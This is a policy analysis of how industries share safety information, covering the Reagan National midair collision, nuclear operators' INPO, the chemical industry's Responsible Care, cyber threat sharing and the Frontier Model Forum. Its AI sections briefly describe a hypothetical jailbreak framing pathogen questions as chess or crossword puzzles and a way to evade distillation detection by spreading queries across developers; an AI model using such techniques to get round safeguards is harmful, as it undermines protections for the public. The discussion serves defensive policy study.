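On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airplane, and the gap was smaller farther from the shore.

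The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, found many warnings that predated the DCA midair collision. The table draws on its chairwoman Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which presented the analysis.

| Evidence of danger | Who had it | What happened to it |
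|---|---|---|
| 85 pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports but didn't identify a heightened risk |
| About 15 collision-avoidance commands a month in airplanes near the airport | ASIAS, from receivers on the ground | Nobody actively monitored them |
| 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA's automatic risk-detection system | Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule |
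| Five or six encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA's radar data | The FAA didn't use the data to count them |
| Controllers' proposals to move the route, first made after a near miss in 2013 | FAA managers | They turned the proposals down |
| Army helicopters flying above the route's maximum height | The Army had no programme to collect the data | The Army didn't know how common it was |

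Some of these failures happened because information wasn't shared. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and didn't ask the FAA for data. PSA belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft were coming to each other. Airliners carry equipment that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, but if the other aircraft doesn't have the equipment, its crew gets no alert. As a result, helicopter pilots often didn't know they had caused an alarm. When one helicopter operator found out that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that timely notice might have prompted other operators to change theirs.

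The FAA had most of the information it needed. Its risk-detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. The FAA also couldn't show that it had done the yearly helicopter route reviews its own rules required. Controllers had identified the crash site as a hotspot and asked for a warning on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules allowed hotspots only for movements on the ground.

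Important warnings are easier to pick out after an accident. Aircraft can pass within a nautical mile of each other safely, and research the NTSB cites suggests that 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts. A large amount of shared data can therefore hide a danger as well as reveal one. But that difficulty doesn't excuse rejecting the proposals, since the controllers had identified the place and the problem years earlier.

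NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its finding of probable cause with the position of the route and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. It lists poor data sharing among the contributing factors. That order seems right because, with better sharing, the Army and PSA would have known about the danger, but only the FAA could move the route. The FAA removed the stretch beside the airport within seven weeks of the crash.

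The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved in one while the data still exist. Without an agreed definition, reviewers could disagree about whether the same event was dangerous, and nobody could tell whether an airport was becoming less safe.

Confidential reporting had also not made all FAA employees feel safe raising problems. Controllers at the airport filed 520 reports with the agency's voluntary programme between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. But some other FAA employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist wouldn't speak to investigators until she had retired. Even when someone does report a hazard, a promise not to punish them doesn't oblige a manager to fix it.

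### The nuclear operators' club

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. US operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects reactors and spreads good practices between them. Operators had realised that an incident at any one plant could lead to the closure of all of them, according to a study of reactor safety by the economist Catherine Hausman (*Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, 2013), which cites Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

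In the earlier model's terms, the spillover $s$ was very large. The advantage $A$ that an operator lost by helping another was also close to zero, because most utilities at the time were local monopolies and state commissions set their prices. A utility in Ohio could share what it knew with one in Florida without losing customers.

The Price-Anderson Act also tied nuclear operators together financially. It requires each operator to buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, which was $375 million in 2010. If an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute up to about $112 million per reactor. With 104 reactors, the joint pool came to roughly $11.6 billion, and an operator with 17 reactors could have owed $1.9 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

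INPO uses this shared interest to put pressure on laggards. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. INPO gives each plant a confidential score, and chief executives learn at closed meetings how their plants compare with everyone else's. Those with poor scores have to face the people who would help pay for an accident. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, also considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise a plant's premiums even if it has had no accident.

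Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, just as it makes pilots more candid. But it also means that people living near a badly run plant can't see its score. They have to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which inspects plants itself, publishes the results and can order a plant to shut down.

The industry's record did improve. The figures below are yearly averages per reactor, worked out from the averages that Hausman reports for 103 reactors.

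| | 1996–1998 | 1999–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Fires | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output as a share of capacity | 76% | 91% |

Hausman says INPO has had a substantial effect by spreading good practices, but these figures can't show how large that effect was. They begin when INPO was almost twenty years old, and INPO covered every US reactor, so there is no group without it for comparison. The NRC was also changing its rules at the time.

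### What happened when reactors had to compete

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition. About half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market. Some feared that the new owners would cut corners, while others expected them to manage the plants better. Hausman (2014) found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that safety improved. The figures here come from the 2013 version of the study.

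Hausman compared the change in safety at each reactor after its sale with the change over the same years at reactors that hadn't been sold. If unplanned shutdowns fell by 30 percent at the sold reactors and 10 percent at the others, she would attribute only the difference to the sales. The comparison is fair if safety would have changed by similar amounts in both groups without the sales. That is plausible, because the sales depended mainly on state electricity laws, and the two groups had no statistically significant differences in safety beforehand.

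She chose measures that would be hard for owners to manipulate. Owners can't hide an unplanned power change, for example, because meters record the electricity that reaches the grid. Reactors ran for more of the year after a sale, which left more time for something to go wrong, so she calculated the results with and without adjusting for output.

| Measure | Change after sale | Change for a given output |
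|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% | −93% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% | −69% |

No result in the first column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For unplanned shutdowns and power changes, the data are compatible with anything from a 36 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. In the second column, the falls in those events and in enforcement actions are significant, but the very large falls in radiation exposure are too imprecise to mean much. The study gives good evidence that competition didn't make these measures much worse, and weaker evidence that it made them better.

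The change of ownership may not account for the whole fall in enforcement actions. Enforcement actions had been rising at the reactors that were later sold, so their number might have fallen somewhat anyway. A utility might also have repaired a poor reactor to make it easier to sell. Hausman checked whether the new owners were hiding more problems. Violations for withholding information or for mistreating workers who raised concerns became less common after the sales, although both were rare.

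The likely reason for the improvement is that an idle reactor loses money. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, while fossil-fuel steam plants cost 4.05 cents. If electricity sold for just the fossil plant's cost, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about 450,000 dollars for every day it stood still. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves. They had good reason to prevent faults that would stop the reactor, and much of that maintenance also makes it safer. (Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents doesn't contradict this, because these reactors made a lot of money whenever they ran.)

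This reasoning doesn't cover a hazard that leaves the reactor running, such as poor storage of spent fuel, unless the NRC notices and orders a shutdown. Hausman (2014) stresses that the result depends heavily on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant that is about to close. The study couldn't measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

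Hausman measured how safe the plants were, but not how much their operators shared with each other. INPO kept working with every operator after competition began, which suggests that the group survived, but it doesn't show whether engineers at competing plants told each other as much as before. If the operators of the sold plants passed their new methods on to the others, her comparison understates the benefit of the sales, because the comparison group improved too.

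### Which of these conditions exist in AI?

Frontier developers meet some of the conditions that made sharing work for airlines and nuclear operators. There are few of them, and an accident at one could hurt them all, but that threat is vaguer than the one nuclear operators faced in 1979. No law makes Google help pay for an accident at OpenAI, as the Price-Anderson Act would if both ran reactors. AI companies also compete much more directly than the utilities did when they founded INPO. They are closer to airlines, which share reports about near misses even though they compete hard for passengers.

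Both industries gave confidential information to an organisation that sold no product and could not punish them. The Frontier Model Forum could fill INPO's role for AI, since it belongs to the companies it serves. AI has no close counterpart to NASA's reporting system, in which an employee can describe a mistake to a neutral agency and the law limits how the regulator can respond. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body without regulatory powers, but it mainly tests models rather than collecting confidential reports from developers' staff.

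Aviation and nuclear power also have frequent small events that experts can count, such as collision-avoidance commands and unplanned shutdowns. AI developers have many small failures too, but as Bucknall and colleagues observed, they haven't agreed on what counts as an incident. If one developer records every successful jailbreak and another records only those that caused harm, pooling their figures won't help much in judging which is safer. Reagan National had the same problem with close encounters, even though distance is much easier to measure than the harm from a chatbot's answer.

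The largest difference between AI and these two industries is in legal power. The FAA can ground an airline and the NRC can close a reactor, but no US agency has comparable authority over frontier models. EU law does allow the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers support sharing as well as enforcement. A pilot gains from the FAA's waiver only because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty, and a reactor owner gains from INPO's advice partly because the NRC might shut the plant. Laggards have less reason to listen to a voluntary programme without sanctions. But the FAA had the data and the authority to move the helicopter route before January 2025 and did not do so. It was checking its own work, so an AI regulator that received shared warnings would need somebody independent to check what it did with them.

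## Why did sharing fall short in the chemical industry and in cybersecurity?

After a disaster, chemical makers founded a programme meant to make every member safer, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But the programme had no outside inspectors, and members' pollution fell no faster than other companies'. In cybersecurity, the US government set up an automated service for exchanging warnings about attacks, but its traffic collapsed within a few years.

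### A programme without penalties

A toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, on 3 December 1984 killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

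The chemical industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in total, covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. Members also held workshops to exchange methods, and large companies helped small ones.

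The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

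### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. US law requires such plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. A pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox divided the pounds released of each chemical, $e_c$, by the amount $q_c$ that must spill before the law requires emergency action:

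$$E = \sum_c \frac{e_c}{q_c}$$

The threshold is 1 pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so 100 pounds of arsenic count as 100 and 5,000 pounds of alcohol count as 1. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of each size and type would normally release in a given year. They considered a plant dirty for its size and type if it released more than that.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students which names they recognised. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because their plants polluted more than similar plants. This pattern, which economists call adverse selection, is what one would expect if companies with bad records have the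 most to gain from a good label. It doesn't prove that they joined in bad faith, since companies that pollute more also have the most to learn.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about 6 percent of the standard deviation in relative emissions each year, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test is weak, however, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't speed up members' improvement.

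The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Perhaps the programme directed public pressure at the companies outside it. But members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them seem to pollute more than they did.

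King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A company that joined got the label whether or not it did the work, which made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. They suggest such a programme needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect members and penalise them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could when the nuclear operators' institute reported a bad plant.

### What happened to rivals' share prices

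Barnett and King used share prices to investigate why companies kept paying for the programme if it didn't reduce pollution. They found 92 accidents, excluding Bhopal, that had injured or killed somebody at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each of 735 companies with chemical operations, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market. They then added up the differences between its actual and expected returns over the five days after each accident at another company.

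Before Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average drop was 1.1 percent. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $55 million instead of $15 million. After Responsible Care began, the drop was negligible.

In Barnett and King's tests, the number of days since Bhopal didn't explain the fall, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to fading memories of the disaster. They also found that rivals lost less when an accident happened at a member's plant, whether or not the rivals were members themselves. Members were therefore paying to protect companies that paid nothing, which makes the programme a public good for the industry. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*,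 likewise finds evidence that companies took part to maintain a benefit for the whole industry, rather than to gain a reward reserved for members.

### Protecting a reputation without earning it

An accident at one company damages others mainly because it makes people suspect them too. If a plant's neighbours have toured it and know what it stores, they learn less from a leak and have less reason to suspect every other plant. Members of Responsible Care gave thousands of tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. It also improved its emergency centre, which connected firefighters with experts on the spilled chemical. Barnett and King think this kind of communication calmed investors and the public, although they didn't measure how much each company did.

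Some of this was useful in itself, because firefighters are safer when they know what is burning and neighbours can prepare for a hazard they know about. But a company can do all of it without fixing unsafe equipment.

Reassuring the public can even weaken a company's motive for sharing. In the model of the monitoring routine, a company helps a rival if $\Delta p\,s\,L$ exceeds the advantage it gives up. The company can reduce its losses from rivals' accidents by making those accidents rarer, or by lowering $s$, the spillover, so that each accident does it less damage. Once public relations have brought $s$ close to zero, a company that cares only about profit has no reason to help its rivals prevent accidents.

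### The case for Responsible Care

The codes covered more than pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used records from 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 to study accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimate that the programme reduced such accidents at members' plants by 69 percent.

In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents the members would have had if they hadn't joined. To do this, they needed a factor that made companies more likely to join but had no direct effect on accidents. They chose the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law already required it to control, because the pollution code cost companies with a high share little extra. Their model gives 4.31 accidents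 per 100 member plants without the programme and 1.32 with it.

This is the best evidence in the programme's favour, but it isn't strong. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone isn't significant at all. Accepting the result also means believing that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members did.

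The same two economists found a much worse result for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. The economists explain the difference between accidents and pollution by who pays and who benefits. An accident costs the company money, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If that is right, members used the shared knowledge that paid for itself and neglected the rest. A voluntary AI programme might follow the same pattern, with companies quick to adopt a method for preventing outages and slow to adopt one that protects only outsiders.

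### What certification changed

The association tightened the programme after these criticisms. Replying to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members' security measures now needed outside verification. The law also expanded to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

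Since 2005, independent auditors have had to certify every member, and members must renew the certificate every three years. The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes. They don't set a limit on its emissions, so a company can hold a certificate and still pollute heavily.

In the published version of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are so rare that such a study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions are easier to measure.

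Members did benefit from having fewer planned government inspections than non-members, according to *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018). Regulators may have taken membership as a sign of good conduct, which would be a mistake if members were no cleaner than non-members. Fewer inspections also reduced one of the few outside checks on the programme.

### Warning each other about cyberattacks

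The case for sharing is more obvious in cybersecurity, because attackers reuse their tools. If a bank finds the internet address from which criminals are sending infected emails and shares it, other banks can block it within minutes. US companies exchange such warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which industries began to set up in the late 1990s with the government's encouragement. Each centre serves one sector, such as finance or health care. A member reports what it has seen, and the centre's staff can remove the member's name, add what they know about the attacker and alert the other members.

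Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed the economics of these centres in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing can give companies the same level of security for less money, but that without further incentives each company will try to free-ride on the others.

A simplified example with made-up figures shows the problem. Two companies each want the protection that $6 million of their own spending would buy. If one shares what it learns, half of its spending also protects the other. When both share, each needs to spend only 4 million, since $4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 6$. If only one shares, it must spend 6 million, while the other needs to spend only 3 million.

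| This company's spending | The other company shares | The other company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **This company shares** | $4 million | $6 million |
| **This company withholds** | $3 million | $6 million |

Sharing never saves a company money directly, and it takes staff time and risks embarrassment, so each company does better by keeping quiet. As a result, both spend 6 million. Gal-Or and Ghose were more optimistic about sharing, but in their model customers reward good security. A bank's customers rarely know which warnings it has passed to other banks. Repeated dealings can help, as they did among the steel mills, but it is hard for members of a centre to see who shares nothing when there are hundreds of them and the centre removes senders' names.

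### The 2015 Act and the government's service

Companies also had legal reasons not to share warnings. A warning that contained customers' personal data might lead to a lawsuit, and a regulator might use a warning against the company that sent it. Some companies also feared breaking antitrust law, although US authorities had said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to do so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 keeps sharing voluntary but protects companies from liability if they share technical signs of an attack in the way it prescribes and first remove irrelevant personal information. It also limits how regulators can use the information they receive.

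The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to build a service that shares cyber threat indicators automatically. In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half and the number of indicators shared fell by over 90 percent.

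The agency in charge attributed most of that second fall to one large contributor, a federal agency that had stopped sending its data because of security concerns about the connection. If one member supplies nine-tenths of the material, its departure looks like the collapse of the whole scheme even if everyone else contributes as before. But the inspector general also found that the service had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and one agency's departure can't explain why so many other participants left.

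The quality of the data probably had more to do with that. A 2020 inspector general's report had already found that the indicators often lacked the context needed to act on them. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 suspicious addresses a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 800 hours a day. The hospital can block them all unchecked, which would cut off some harmless websites its doctors use, or it can ignore them. A sharing centre that sends ten warnings with an explanation may be more useful, though it would look much worse in a count of indicators.

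Supporters of sharing have a reasonable defence. Members of the centres say that early warnings help them stop attacks that have already hit somebody else, and trade associations lobbied Congress to renew the Act. A blocked attack leaves little evidence of the damage it would have done. Participant numbers can also understate the reach of sharing, because one centre may pass what it receives to hundreds of members. The government's service may still not have been worth its cost, but its traffic could have declined because companies moved their warnings to private channels rather than because they stopped sharing them.

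The Act has become less dependable. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September 2026. It covers warnings shared after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Short extensions are a poor basis for a long-term sharing agreement, because companies' lawyers can't tell them what protection they will have in a year's time.

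### Different failures, different remedies

Sharing fell short in the two industries for several separate reasons, and fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, participants left the government's service while the Act's protection from lawsuits was fully in force, so fear of lawsuits can't have been the main reason. Certification gave outsiders a role in checking chemical companies, but auditors who check only the management system can't penalise a company for its emissions.

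| Cause | How it reduced the benefit | A remedy that fits | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | Members kept the Responsible Care label without improving | Outside inspectors who measure results and can withdraw the label | Companies that never join |
| Adverse selection | Dirtier companies had more reason to join | A minimum standard for entry | The worst companies lose access to help |
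| Legal fear | Companies kept quiet about attacks | Lasting legal protection for specified kinds of sharing | Companies still have no positive reason to share |
| Low-quality data | Recipients couldn't tell which warnings mattered | Fewer warnings, with context and follow-up | Somebody must pay for the analysts |
| Dependence on one contributor | Most of the traffic stopped when it left | Several large contributors and a reliable connection | Each may wait for the others to contribute |

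Adverse selection is the hardest of these problems to deal with, because careless companies most need their rivals' knowledge. A programme could let any company attend its workshops but certify only those with good results. This would be harder in AI, where some of the most useful material, such as known ways around a classifier, is too dangerous to give to a company that might not protect it.

Dependence on one contributor may also be a bigger problem in AI than it was in cybersecurity. The developer with the best safety research could easily supply most of the material in a sharing scheme. If that company left after a change of management or a quarrel with a rival, the others would lose most of the new material at once.

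## What do AI industry bodies do to spread safety practices?

Since March 2025, an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has let them warn each other in confidence about attacks on their models and about the models' dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can see little of this sharing. In 2026, three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also began planning a second body to set safety standards, but they had not yet set it up by early December.

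### The Frontier Model Forum

Four companies founded the Forum in July 2023 and invited others to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member companies in June testimony to a congressional subcommittee. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, but this leaves out the Chinese developers.

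The Frontier Model Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. None of them involves inspecting or penalising members. The Forum also describes itself as "industry-supported", so it depends on the companies it would have to criticise. The nuclear operators' institute has the same weakness, but it inspects its members and has a regulator's backing.

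The Forum spreads safety practices by publishing short papers called issue briefs, which any developer can use, and by running a confidential exchange for members only. The exchange is the more unusual of the two.

### What members agreed to share

Frontier Model Forum staff spent about a year working out with members' technical experts and lawyers what the companies could tell each other. All the members then signed an agreement, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The first two columns below follow the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, and the third gives a likely reason for a member to withhold information.

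| Category | The Forum's examples | Why a member might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities: flaws that defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, harmful material planted in training data | The flaw is embarrassing, and somebody could leak it before the repair |
| Threats: attempts to break into models or manipulate them | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | The evidence may include customers' data |
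| Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously | The warning shows how good an unreleased model is |

Suppose an engineer at one member company finds that a model will answer forbidden questions about pathogens if the user asks them as a chess puzzle. The Forum has said little publicly about its day-to-day procedure. The engineer's company would probably check that the finding falls within the agreement, which covers only risks unique to frontier AI, then remove customers' names and anything that reveals product plans, and send the other five companies the prompt with a note on why it seems to work.

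The companies that receive the prompt try it on their own models. Perhaps three find that it works and retrain their classifiers, while the other two learn that they were already protected against it. One of the three might notice that the trick also works with crossword clues and report this to the first company. That report is the most valuable step because it gives the first company a reason to keep sharing.

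A single agreement also saves a lot of legal work. Six companies sharing in pairs would need 15 contracts, and a seventh would need six more.

Information about capabilities of concern is probably the hardest category to share. A developer that discovers its new model can plan a cyberattack unaided would help other developers by warning them early, because their next models may soon be able to do the same. But rivals would also learn from the warning how far ahead the developer is. Leaving out the model's score helps only partly, because rivals can still draw conclusions from the developer's sudden interest in a new test.

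*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Frontier Model Forum paper of May 2026, distinguishes sharing between members from incident reporting and incident response. Incident reporting runs in one direction, typically from a company to a regulator, within a fixed time after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage while it is happening, and involves the company's own teams and the people affected. Members can share information before any accident happens. Because telling five rivals about a danger doesn't inform the authorities, a government can't rely on the Forum's channel to learn about accidents.

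### What outsiders can check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year of the agreement reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None of these is clearly a capability of concern, which fits the guess that companies are most reluctant to share those, but the update is too short to show whether the guess is right.

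| What the Forum asserts | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| All members signed the agreement | The names of the members, but not the terms |
| Members have shared information in every category | Nothing beyond a few general examples |
| The information made models safer | Nothing, without knowing which flaws members fixed because of a warning |
| The system protects trade secrets and complies with antitrust law | Nothing, unless a dispute reaches a court or a regulator |
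| Meetings with experts led to published briefs | The briefs themselves |

The Forum could publish how many items members shared in a year, how many members contributed at least one, and how long recipients typically took to act. NASA publishes how many reports and alerts pass through its confidential aviation scheme. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that companies haven't fixed yet, but publishing these figures wouldn't help criminals.

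Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a healthy exchange from one that has nearly stopped. The public knows how far the US government's cyber-threat service declined because an inspector general counted its traffic, but nobody has that job at the Forum. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had successfully established its sharing mechanism, which is probably true, but this claim also comes from the Forum itself.

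### Where safety and profit coincide

Members have a strong commercial reason to warn each other about adversarial distillation, in which a company sends a powerful model a huge number of questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model can reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with much less computing power, according to *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, an article on the news site The AI Report about leading developers acting together against the practice. The site is a weak source, and the Forum's public examples don't mention distillation by name. But the account is plausible, because the agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model and legislators are also concerned about copying. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill to protect AI companies that share information about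 certain dangers, including cyber threats, biological threats and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Pooling information should work well against copying. Someone who needs 900,000 answers to copy AI models could collect 300,000 from each of three developers. If each developer investigates only customers who ask more than 500,000 questions, none of them would catch this. If they compared the payment details and timing of suspicious accounts, the pattern would be clear.

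AI companies have a real safety reason to warn each other about attempts to copy their models, because a copy may have most of the original's dangerous knowledge and none of its safeguards. But a company that cared only about profit would share the same warnings, since a copier takes customers from every developer it copies and a developer loses nothing by helping its rivals catch one. Reports of members exchanging these warnings are therefore good evidence that the channel works, but poor evidence that companies will use it when sharing is against their commercial interests. Customers, who benefit from cheaper models, would also be right to ask whether the companies are sharing warnings to protect the public or to keep prices high.

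### From a meeting to a safety framework

The clearest public record of a practice spreading through the Frontier Model Forum concerns biological risk. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum brought in outside biosafety experts to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and those meetings informed three issue briefs. A brief from December 2024 offers a common vocabulary for biological tests and sorts them by method and subject. Another, from March 2025, proposes three tiers for sharing the results, starting with those suitable for the public. The proposal is meant to balance openness against information hazards and "attention hazards", the danger that publicity will show somebody with bad intentions which ideas are worth pursuing.

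The available evidence doesn't link the briefs to any member's safety framework. Even a framework that used the same categories wouldn't prove much, because the briefs draw on the members' own thinking. Suppose Anthropic already sorted its tests by method and subject, described this at a Forum meeting, and then found its approach in the published brief. The brief would match Anthropic's framework without having changed it. Evidence that the Forum had spread the practice would have to include a company that worked differently before the brief and then changed, and preferably a document in which its staff explained why.

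The Forum's work on dual-use prompts, which are questions with both harmless and harmful uses, may offer a better chance to trace how a safety practice spreads. For example, either a medical student or a poisoner could ask how a toxin affects nerve cells. The Forum used its sharing agreement to develop advice on how models should answer such questions, along with sets of questions for testing the models, and planned to reveal more later in 2026. Without asking anyone to disclose secrets, researchers could put the same few hundred borderline questions to members' and non-members' models before and after members adopt the advice. If the answers from members' models became more alike and those from non-members' models didn't, that would be decent evidence of the Forum's influence.

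### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The Forum helps companies that want to learn from each other, but it can't tell them that a model isn't ready. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, based the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most brokerage firms that sell shares to the public have to belong.

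Under the proposal, the new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". The developer of such a model would submit it for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

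Several parts of the plan would spread safety practices directly. The body would encourage companies to publish technical details of their models, vet important staff and fund safety research properly. It would also replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would initially help write the tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to become able to write its own and keep the questions secret. The industry would then have a common library of test questions, which each developer might otherwise leave others to build.

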